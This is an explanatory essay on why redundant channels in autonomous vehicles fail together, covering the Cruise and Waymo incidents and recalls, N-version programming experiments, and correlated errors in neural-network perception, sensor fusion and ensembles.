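The pullover was a safety response meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but it relied on the same tracking and map data that were already wrong. Cruise's system could switch to backup equipment when it found a hardware or software malfunction. The error did not trigger a switch because the components were working as built.

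The car finally stopped because the pedestrian's body made its wheels turn at different rates, and the system treated the mismatch as a degraded condition. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). Nobody had designed the wheel check to find a trapped person, but it worked because wheel rotation does not depend on lidar tracks or the map. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

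Giving the imaginary robotaxi's channel B its own lidars might not have prevented this. A person lying close to the bumper could be hidden from both sets, and identical collision software would then make the same error. A simpler response, such as staying put after any impact with an unidentified object, depends on much less of the world model being right, but a stationary car in traffic is also a hazard. Koopman suggests a short wait for a remote operator as a compromise. In San Francisco the operators connected within about five seconds, by which time the car was already moving.

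All 950 vehicles in the resulting recall had the same collision software. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, quotes Cruise as stating that the updated version would have kept the car stationary.

### Repairing every car at once

Shared software has an advantage after a failure, because a company can correct one program and copy it to every car, while a human driver who learns something from a crash passes it on to few others. Waymo applied weather limits and map changes to all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the San Antonio incident. It began installing new software within nine days of the Phoenix collisions.

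Running the same software in every car need not increase the expected number of failures across a fleet. Suppose 4,000 cars share a defect that causes one failure a day somewhere in the fleet, and the company takes 30 days to repair it, so there are 30 failures. If the company instead ran ten different programs on 400 cars each, and each program had its own defect that caused failures at the same rate per car, there would still be 30 failures over the same 30 days, three from each program. The company would also have ten defects to repair, and each would probably take longer to notice because it would cause a failure only once every ten days.

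The calculation favours sharing software, but it assumes that failures are spread evenly over time and that the repair works. Failures often happen close together. A storm can flood many roads in one evening, and five Waymo cars entered Phoenix construction zones in one day. In Phoenix in 2023, even a limit imposed the same day would have come too late for the second car.

Software repairs also take longer than restrictions on where cars may drive. The towed-vehicle update reached the last car 32 days after the collisions. Waymo installed the new construction-zone software between 16 and 29 June 2026, six weeks after the Bay Area events and 11 weeks after the first one in Phoenix. It had restricted freeway driving after the Bay Area events and began to resume it on 25 June. For flooded roads, Waymo had only the interim limits in May, when NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto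 a Flooded Roadway* (2026) required an amended filing describing the final remedy.

Koopman reports that Cruise's leadership kept the fleet on the road after the October 2023 crash instead of restricting it, and that the chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". That was a weak reason to keep operating, because every car with the same software could have made the same mistake after a similar impact. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the crash.

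A repair can also fail in every car at once. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo reported that every affected car already had the corrected software. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents dated from after the update. The update may still have helped, since the fleet was growing and the later period may have been longer, but installing an update in every car is poor evidence that the problem is gone.

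The construction-zone repair looks doubtful as well. Less than five months after the last car received the June update, Waymo issued another recall because its cars were entering closed freeway lanes. The June and November defects may have different causes in the code, but they led to much the same mistake on the road. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that the cars were staying off freeways until Waymo had a final fix. Days before the recall, California had barred them from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA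 software recalls covering its robotaxis*, while Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

Every update can put a new defect into every car. Installing it in stages over two or three weeks gives a company time to notice problems in the first cars, but if the update fixes an older defect, the other cars keep that defect for longer.

On balance, fast repair is a good reason to run one program across a fleet, provided that the company detects failures early and is willing to stop the cars. It is a much weaker reason to run one program on both channels, A and B, of a single car. Cars in a fleet do not back each other up, so their failures add up but do not defeat a safeguard. B, however, has to work the moment A fails, and an update the next day is too late for the people in or near that car. A company could keep a single release for the whole fleet and still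 give B a separately written program, which would help to the extent that the two programs fail on different inputs.

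## Whether independently written software fails independently

One remedy for a bug that channels A and B share is to have a different team write the program for each channel. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed this in 1977 under the name N-version programming. Several teams write their own versions from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority's answer. N-version programming is a form of design diversity, which means building channels differently so that they do not share faults.

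The proposal relied on separate teams rarely making the same mistake. If versions fail independently, three mediocre programs can do better than one excellent program. Testing also becomes cheap, because a company can run two versions side by side and assume that both are right whenever they agree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a suggestion to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists, and describes a large experiment testing whether versions fail independently.

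### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

The task came from an aerospace company. Each program received simulated radar echoes and had to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fitted inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results according to rules supplied with the input.

Students in advanced classes wrote the versions, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They could consult any textbook but not each other, and had to send questions by email so that nobody picked up extra hints in conversation. An earlier trial elsewhere had exposed ambiguities in the specification. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that testing would not remove the same common faults from all of them.

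Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more random cases and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each case represented an unusual radar event, and they estimated that a million of them would equal about 20 years of use.

The 27 versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. At least three failed together on 704 cases, when less than one would be expected. Eight versions failed together on two cases.

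Versions written by teams in different places still failed on the same cases. One Virginia version failed 323 times, and one Irvine version failed on all of those cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they could do from the angle at one of the points. That angle is 180 degrees if the point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one student forgot one of these possibilities. The mistake made one version fail in 231 cases and another in 37 of those same cases.

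Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. That works in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the programs went wrong in borderline cases. Each of the four programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, yet the mistake caused joint failures in only eight cases. Programs with the same mistake can therefore fail on different inputs. But Knight and Leveson later found that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in very different parts of the programs.

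Running several versions still helped a great deal. The table gives failures per million cases, averaged over all possible pairs and trios of the 27 versions and calculated from the published counts.

| Arrangement | Observed | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 700 | 700 |
| Two versions, one must work | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three versions, two must work | 37 | 1.1 |

Adding a second version prevented 98% of failures, but the pairs and trios of versions still failed about 35 times as often as they would have if versions failed independently. In the formula for two equal channels, 13 joint failures per million correspond to an error correlation ρ of about 0.02.

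Individual results varied widely around these averages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some of the trios were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students objected to the experiment on several grounds. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

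The critics said that the students had worked casually, without a prescribed method, and that 200 test cases were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, and that the average failure rate of 0.07% was much lower than the 27% in one of the critics' experiments. They conceded that the critics' inputs may have been unusually hard. They also knew of no evidence that more testing removes shared faults in particular. In a separate study of eight versions, Leveson and a colleague had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures.

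Another objection, from Mark Joseph, one of the former students, was that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failed versions agree on the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. For the robotaxi, three conflicting steering commands are much less dangerous than a wrong majority if the disagreement triggers a safe stop, but something still has to carry out the stop. The distinction made no difference in this experiment, because voting separately on each of a program's 241 outputs gave the same results.

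The critics also argued that the task was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in the critics' later study. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were tiny by industrial standards and that the longer specification left less room for diversity because it prescribed the algorithms.

The use of students is a more serious limitation, but the critics' experiments also used them. Professionals might not have avoided correlated failures either, since one participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience wrote a version whose failures correlated with those of a version by a student who had none.

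The critics' claim to have obtained different results was weak. They counted identical faults and found few, but did not report how often versions failed on the same input. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) reports a larger NASA-sponsored experiment that used 20 versions from four universities. Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, were among its authors. According to Knight and Leveson, this experiment also found that the versions did not fail independently.

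Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and that nobody should assume it in a critical system without evidence. The objections do not refute this. It is much less certain how strongly failures would correlate between versions of a million-line program written by professionals.

### Why isolated teams fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained mathematically that some inputs are harder than others for every team, so versions can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

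Of all the versions that teams might write for a given specification, a proportion θ(x) fail on input x. This proportion is the difficulty of x. If two teams work separately, their versions amount to two random draws from all the possible versions. The two versions fail independently on a given x, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)².

Nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure probability is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

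P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the failure probability p of a single version, so the first term is p², the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance of difficulty is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds p². It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, meaning that each causes 10% of versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version fails on 1% × 10% of inputs, or 1 in 1,000. Two versions both fail on 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the 1 in a million expected if they failed independently. If one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the other has a 10% chance of failing instead of 0.1%.

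The table compares this with two other ways of spreading the same average difficulty. Figures are failures per million inputs.

| How difficulty is spread | One version | Two versions, one must work | Three versions, two must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 0.1% of versions | 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 1% of inputs each defeat 10% of versions | 1,000 | 100 | 280 |
| 0.1% of inputs defeat every version | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

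Testing versions one at a time could not distinguish these three cases, because the failure rate is the same in all three. The difference shows only when several versions are run on the same inputs.

Voting does harm on any input that more than half of all versions would get wrong. If 60% of versions would mispredict the path of a pickup towed at an angle, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. Correlated failures also increase the number of versions needed for very high reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions failed independently, a vote among five would bring this below 1 in a billion, but under their model it takes 17 versions.

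The model describes averages over many possible pairs, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Two versions can even have no failures in common. Engineers also can't calculate the variance for a new project, because estimating θ(x) would take many versions of the same program.

### Making the teams work differently

Eckhardt and Lee's teams differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller asked in 1989 what happens if a company makes them use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Their paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, gives each method its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard for teams using one method may be easy for teams using another. The joint failure probability becomes:

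P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. If inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

In the example above, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard for each method, and that each hard input defeats 10% of that method's versions. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, a pair with one version from each fails together on 1 input in 10,000, as before. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the pair fails together on 1 in 20,000. The overlap has to shrink to 1% before the rate falls to 1 in a million, as it would be for independent versions. With no overlap, the pair never fails together. Using different methods is therefore likely to help, but matching independence requires the two sets of hard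 inputs to be almost completely separate.

Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one set of experimental data, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. In the data from the 27 versions, the correlation was positive. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

Diversity can also make a pair of programs less reliable. If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a pair with one program from each method may fail together more often than two programs written with method A. This matters when a company builds a backup channel cheaply because it assumes the channel only has to be different.

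Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of the actual pair of versions. This is feasible for some systems, such as the computerised protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. It was tested with about 46,000 simulated demands, which gives 99% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 if there are no failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that versions fail independently at the much lower failure rates life-critical systems need.

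### Several versions or one good one

A company could instead spend the money for extra versions on improving a single program. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued firmly for several versions, especially where failure is costly. He accepted that versions fail together more often than independence predicts, but argued that using three ordinary versions with a vote still improves reliability more than replacing an ordinary program with a state-of-the-art one. He expected this advantage to grow as reliability targets rose.

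Littlewood, Popov and Strigini checked that expectation against the two large experiments in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000). With all 27 of Knight and Leveson's versions included, the average trio failed 19 times less often than the average single version. They then removed the least reliable versions one at a time to imitate better programming. The advantage fell to sevenfold after four removals but rose to 92-fold after 15, broadly as Hatton had predicted.

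The NASA data showed the opposite trend. That experiment tested its versions under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting reduced failures 64-fold in a condition where single versions failed on about 6 inputs in 1,000, but only twofold in the condition where they were most reliable. Neither experiment was designed to study this question, and the researchers say nobody can predict which trend a new project will follow.

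Voting reduced the average failure rate in all of these comparisons, which is strong evidence of some benefit. It is less clear whether the benefit is worth the cost. The computer scientist Lui Sha argued in 2001 that a company might do better to spend its whole budget on one program than to write three to halve its failures. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) describes how the technique gained popularity and then fell out of favour.

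Some of the benefit is available without writing a second program. Littlewood and colleagues cite field data from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy kept working through 82% of software-caused failures because the two machines were rarely in exactly the same state. Some faults are much more likely to recur. When Knight and a colleague reran failed cases from the missile experiment with slightly altered inputs, the probability of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. A separately written program helps most with faults near the top of that range.

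The cost of writing multiple versions may soon matter less. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. But if one model writes them all, it may make the same mistake in each, so having many versions is not evidence that they fail on different inputs.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

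In a 2012 paper, Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a way to avoid estimating the correlation in two-channel systems where one channel is "possibly perfect". A perfect channel would never fail, whatever happened on the road. The main channel, A, is complex and sometimes fails. The second channel, B, is so simple that its makers may have removed every fault, and a mathematical proof or exhaustive checking can support the belief that they have.

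Let p be the probability that A fails on a given case, as before, and let q be the probability that B is not perfect. The argument makes the worst assumption about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. Then:

P(both fail) ≤ p × q

If A fails on 1 case in 10,000 and B has a 1% chance of containing any fault, the pair fails on at most 1 case in a million.

The probability that A fails can be multiplied by q because q is the probability that B contains a fault, not the rate at which B fails. With two ordinary channels, a hard input raises both failure probabilities at once. But no input can change whether B contains a fault, because that is fixed before the car is driven.

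The weak point is q. Engineers can count A's failures, but q expresses their confidence in a proof and its assumptions. Their doubts about the two channels may also have a common source. Suppose the 1% chance of a fault in B comes from a possible misunderstanding in the specification, and the same misunderstanding would make A fail on 1 case in 1,000. The limit for the pair is then 1 in 100,000, ten times the simple product.

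The argument also requires B to be simple. A program that compares a measured distance with a stopping distance might qualify, though it still depends on the measurement. A neural network that recognises pedestrians would not qualify. Some driving systems pair a complex planner with a simple checker.

### The specification they all share

Design diversity does not protect against an error in the specification, because every team will implement the same error. If the specification requires the vehicle to slow down and continue through standing water, two programs that implement this rule correctly will both drive into a flood. A second team might have protected the number conversion that failed on Ariane 501, but it would have worked from the same requirements, which left out the new rocket's trajectory.

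Writing several specifications helps only if different people write them. Kelly and Avizienis gave programmers three specifications in three languages, but one person had written them all, so Knight and Leveson considered them independent only in their wording. Another group wrote two specifications separately and compared them using formal mathematical methods, which let the group find and repair mistakes before programming began. Both specifications still have to start from someone's account of what the system is for.

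Keeping teams apart can make specification errors harder to find. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 airliners, although their certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because, according to Littlewood and colleagues, it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against errors in the requirements. Both manufacturers used different types of processor in their redundant computers.

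## Correlated errors in machine-learned perception

In N-version programming, people write the rules that the code follows. The software that recognises pedestrians instead uses a neural network, which learns from a large number of labelled examples. A training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. The examples largely serve as the specification. If channels A and B contain separately trained networks, both are likely to make errors on anything missing from both sets of examples.

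If redundant perception systems all miss the same object, the car may not brake for it. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of an automated car crossing traffic at a junction without signals. In about half of them, they distorted the information that the planning software received. Missed vehicles and blind regions both significantly raised the odds of a collision.

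### Why separately trained networks miss the same things

Suppose an overturned lorry turns up on average once in 10 million kilometres, and the developers of A and B have each recorded 1 million kilometres in different cities. Each dataset has about a 90% chance of containing no overturned lorry, and the chance that neither contains one is about 82%. Although the developers collected their data independently, they will probably have the same gap because the object is rare everywhere. A network may still recognise the lorry from its wheels or outline, but both networks would have to generalise from similar examples of upright lorries.

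Labels can also create shared blind spots. Many researchers train and test detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the benchmark scores ten classes of object, ignores vehicles more than 50 metres away and pedestrians more than 40 metres away, and leaves out any object that returned no lidar or radar signal. A detector tuned to this score therefore gets no credit for finding a mattress on the road, or for using cameras alone to spot a pedestrian whom the lidar and radar both missed.

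Labelling mistakes also cause correlated errors. If labellers regularly overlook pedestrians behind parked cars, both networks learn to ignore those pedestrians. If the test set has the same labelling mistakes, the shared miss counts as correct and is left out of the measured error correlation.

Developers also reuse each other's networks, often adapting a published one already trained on a large, general collection of images instead of starting from random weights. *FOMO-3D* (2026) combines a lidar detector with a pretrained image model called OWL. In its examples, the combination finds a traffic cone and a construction vehicle that a lidar-only detector missed. But in one scene OWL produced many duplicate detections of construction workers, and some remained in the final output. If A and B both used OWL, they might both detect the same nonexistent workers.

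The remaining cause is the difficulty of the scene itself, which would persist even with perfect training data. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels and returns few laser points, so every network has little information to use. Eckhardt and Lee described the same varying difficulty for programs. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, compares three detector designs on the same scenes to distinguish hard scenes from weaknesses in a particular design. If all three do badly, the scene is hard, but if only one does, using a different design in the second channel could help.

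### Experiments with small networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how much each kind of separation reduces correlation. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to sort small photographs into ten kinds of animal and machine. The two networks in a pair had either the same training images or none in common. Their architectures (the arrangement of a network's layers) were either identical or differed by one extra layer, and they used either the same method or different methods for choosing the random starting weights. The researchers trained every combination ten times.

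Changing the architecture or the starting weights moved the correlation by no more than 0.01. Using separate training images reduced it noticeably, but it stayed high. The values in the last column of the table are calculated from the published figures using the formula for two equal channels.

| Task | Training images | Error correlation | Average accuracy | Both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
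| Letters | Same | 0.71 | 91% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 90% | 6.4% |
| Photographs | Same | 0.73–0.74 | 72% | 23% |
| Photographs | Separate | 0.65–0.66 | 66% | 26% |

Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation between their errors but did not make the pairs safer. On letters, both networks failed together about as often as before. On photographs, they did so more often, because each network had become less accurate. This loss of accuracy is hard to explain, since every network in the comparison trained on half of the available images. A company that splits one collection between two networks would expect some loss, because each network learns from fewer examples.

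The researchers also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. For letters, the correlation was at least 0.96 in the four most confident groups, even with separate training data, and fell to about 0.25 only in the least confident group. Some of this follows from the sorting, because two confident networks usually give the same answer. But a second network was still least useful against confident mistakes, which are the hardest to catch in other ways.

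Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to remove the correlation through training. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, the training program added a penalty of −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that the other network assigned to the same wrong answer. The penalty is close to zero when q is small and grows without limit as q approaches 1. A weight, λ, set how much the penalty counted relative to ordinary accuracy.

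A moderate penalty (λ = 7.5) reduced the correlation for letters to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the two networks' pooled answer by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. Raising λ to 200 reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. A different penalty, aimed at the correlation itself, made the correlation negative but improved the networks' combined results by less.

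With five networks, the strongest penalty produced one good network and four poor ones, whose accuracies ranged from 39% to 73%. Under ordinary training, each of the five was 91% accurate, and all five were wrong on the same 4% of the letters. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only about 6 letters in a million.

Different views of the same object worked better. In the last experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle. The mean correlation was about 0.25 without any penalty. The individual networks were 70% to 82% accurate, and pooling their answers raised accuracy to 89%. Pooling five networks that all saw the same letter had raised accuracy only from 91% to about 92%. But all five networks with different views still failed together on 3% of the digits, about 30 times as often as they would have if their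 failures were independent.

These toy tasks from 2021 used tiny images and networks with two or three main layers, so the exact correlations are weak evidence about a modern detector on a street.

### Measurements on driving detectors

Two studies from October 2026 tested conditions closer to those in a real car. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several detectors on 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and counted missed objects and false detections as errors. One small detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19% of the objects in an average image. Five detectors with different architectures, including YOLOv8n, were all wrong on the same 4.4% of objects. If the other four were as error-prone as YOLOv8n and the errors were independent, all five would be wrong together on only about 0.03%.

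The error correlation depended heavily on which detectors were paired. If the two detectors in each pair are equally accurate, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 for YOLOv8n and its close relative YOLOv11n, but only about 0.2 for two unrelated designs, FCOS and SSD. This does not contradict Gottschalk and colleagues, who changed the architecture only by adding a layer. Pairing detectors that work in different ways appears to reduce shared errors more than pairing variants of one design.

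Nagao and Machida also gave YOLOv8n a second camera 30 centimetres to the side of the first. YOLOv8n was wrong in both views for 15.5% of objects. When YOLOv8n and a different network, RT-DETR, both processed the original image, they were both wrong for 9.6%. This is discouraging for designs in which channel B runs channel A's network on its own nearby cameras. However, the comparison is somewhat biased against the second camera, because the researchers scored it on the objects visible from the first.

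This diversity was hard to turn into better output. The usual score for detectors, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false detections. FCOS and SSD shared the fewest errors of any pair, but accepting every object that either reported gave a score of 0.55, below the 0.57 of FCOS alone, probably because this rule also accepts the false detections of both. RetinaNet scored highest of the five individual detectors, at 0.588. A vote among four detectors reached 0.609, but no voting rule applied to all five matched RetinaNet's score.

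One might expect a camera and a lidar to fail more independently than two networks that share a camera. Cao, Jaber and colleagues tested this in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) by running a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same real drives from nuScenes. They recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

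| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 19% | 16% | 5% | 3% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 43% | 31% | 20% | 13% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62% | 43% | 35% | 27% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77% | 62% | 58% | 48% | 0.51 |
| All distances | 54% | 40% | 31% | 21% | 0.40 |

The miss rates are high partly because the labels include distant and largely hidden objects, each frame counts separately, and a box placed too far from the object counts as a miss. They don't represent a robotaxi's performance, because a car has many frames in which to detect a pedestrian, and companies presumably have better detectors than these two.

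Some of the correlation at long range may come from the benchmark. It doesn't score vehicles beyond 50 metres, and only about 122,000 of the labelled objects in these drives fall within the scoring limits. Both detectors were trained on nuScenes and may never have been optimised to detect objects beyond those limits. This cannot explain the correlation at 10 to 30 metres, where nearly all the objects are scored.

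The camera's value as a backup depends on distance. Up to 10 metres, it found two-thirds of the objects that the lidar missed. Between 10 and 30 metres, it found just over a third, and beyond 50 metres only 6%. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) needs about 26 metres to stop on a dry road, so the middle band matters most in a city. Ferreira and Fallahi recommend judging redundant sensors by the capabilities and failure conditions they cover, not by their number. By that standard, this camera is a good backup for objects close to the car but a poor one at distances where the car could still stop in time.

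The type of object matters too. The camera alone detected 17% of traffic cones but only 3% of trucks, because a cone is small and returns few laser points. When Cao and colleagues substituted weaker camera detectors, the proportions changed, but detecting pedestrians still depended on the camera more than detecting cars did. A second sensor therefore protects against some misses. However, when failures are rare, a correlation of just 0.01 cancels most of the benefit of redundancy, and none of these measurements shows a correlation nearly that low.

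Correlation between errors at miss rates of 20% or 50% may differ from correlation among the rare failures of a finished product, and nobody outside the companies can measure the latter. A developer who estimates joint failures should at least allow for dependence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a binomial model for redundant sensors, which assumes that their errors are independent, and a beta-binomial model, which drops that assumption.

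### Fusion as a shared dependency

The detectors described so far each produce their own list of objects. Many driving systems instead combine the sensor data inside one network, which is called fusion. One part of the network turns the camera images into a grid of numbers, another does the same for the lidar or radar data, and a later part merges the two grids and detects objects in the result. All detections pass through the same final layers, so an error there affects the output regardless of which sensor picked up the object, and a second sensor cannot correct it.

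Training creates another dependency because it optimizes the network for correct detections without requiring the sensors to be equally useful. If the camera supplies most of the useful information in the training data, the network learns to rely on it, and the other sensor may have too little influence to compensate when the images are bad.

Something like this seems to have happened in the five camera–radar designs that Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. Two of the designs detect objects and three estimate distances across the image. The researchers degraded the camera images in eight ways and the radar data in three, always leaving the other sensor's data unchanged.

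The camera perturbations did far more damage than the radar perturbations. At their strongest, they lowered the detection scores of both object detectors by about 25%. The researchers altered only the front camera, one of six on the nuScenes cars, so the loss in the forward view may have been much larger. The worst radar perturbation lowered one detector's score by 4% and the other's by 8%. Even a mild camera perturbation multiplied one distance estimator's average error by 3.5, while no radar perturbation raised any distance estimator's error by more than about 21%.

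These designs withstand bad radar data largely because they make little use of radar. With 70% of the radar points removed, the two detectors' scores fell by only about 3%. Zhou and colleagues explain that such designs commonly find candidate objects in the image first and then keep only the radar measurements that match a candidate. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the network discards even a correct radar return from that pedestrian because it matches no candidate, so the radar cannot compensate for the camera's error.

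The comparison is limited because blurred images and faulty radar readings have no common scale of severity, and because the radars on the nuScenes cars return few points. A network with a better radar might give it more weight. The study also leaves out cases where both sensors degrade together. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) notes that robustness tests usually corrupt one sensor at a time, although severe weather can affect camera and lidar at once.

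Fusion can also hide a degraded sensor from the rest of the car. Possenti and colleagues point out that a fused network may compensate for the degradation without identifying which sensor is at fault. The output still looks normal, so nothing prompts a repair, and the car may continue with one working sensor where its designers assumed two.

Withholding sensors during training can teach a network to work with whichever sensor is left. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes a network whose fusion stage trains with both camera and lidar half of the time, the camera alone a quarter of the time and lidar alone the remaining quarter. This training does not help when a sensor supplies wrong data that looks normal, unless the network also learns to recognise such data. Cao and colleagues instead gave four fused networks a map of how reliable each sensor is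 in each direction and at each distance. Scores rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points out of 100, and engineers can inspect the map before the car drives.

A more thorough solution is to detect objects separately from each sensor's data and combine only the resulting lists. This was somewhat less accurate than fusing the data earlier in tests by Cao and colleagues, scoring 66.7 out of 100, compared with 67.3 to 72.1 for the four unmodified fused networks and 65.5 for the lidar detector alone.

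For the hypothetical robotaxi, these tradeoffs suggest making channel A more capable than channel B. A could use the most accurate fused network, while B, which only has to bring the car to a safe stop, could use lidar and radar without the camera. B would miss more cones and could not read traffic lights. But bad camera images could not disable both channels, which could happen if each had a full set of sensors and the same fused network.

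### What agreement between networks is worth

An ensemble is a group of networks that do the same task. Developers average their outputs to improve accuracy and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. For example, a car could slow down whenever its networks disagree about what lies ahead.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes such a vote and suggests varying the networks' architectures, data subsets or starting weights. According to the paper, ensembles help because their members make independent errors. In the small-network experiments, varying the starting weights achieved almost nothing, so networks that differ only in their starting weights should not count as independent votes.

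The value of agreement between two networks depends on how often each is right. Suppose A and B each answer "clear" or "blocked", and each is wrong 1% of the time on familiar roads. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong about 1 time in 10,000. With an error correlation of 0.4, it is wrong about 1 time in 250, which is still better than 1 in 100 for either network alone.

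If the object is instead unfamiliar and each network is wrong 60% of the time, then with the same correlation, an answer on which they agree is wrong 64% of the time. Agreement now slightly raises the probability of error. The networks' outputs look the same in both cases, so the car has no way to distinguish them.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from a US government laboratory, describes a simulation in which five detectors made the same error. The detectors, all trained on the same collection of everyday photographs, were run on a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, their average confidence was practically zero at the point where the car had to start braking. They agreed almost perfectly because all of them had missed the sign. Their average confidence passed the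 required level only within about 13.5 metres of the sign, roughly half the stopping distance.

In another run, in clear weather, the sign had an altered colour and texture. From 44 to 35 metres away, the detectors' average confidence was about 0.65 and they disagreed widely. Three metres closer, their average confidence had fallen to 0.15 and they disagreed less. A monitor that measures only disagreement would have indicated less risk just as the ensemble as a whole stopped detecting the sign. Vassilev and colleagues chose these runs to illustrate problems, and in many others the detectors recognised the sign in time.

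Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is therefore a useful warning, but agreement proves little. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, notes that networks trained on the same data often disagree more where that data is thin. But an ensemble does not compare a new scene with the training examples. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace engineering simulations, states that members with highly correlated solutions will show little uncertainty even when their common answer is inaccurate.

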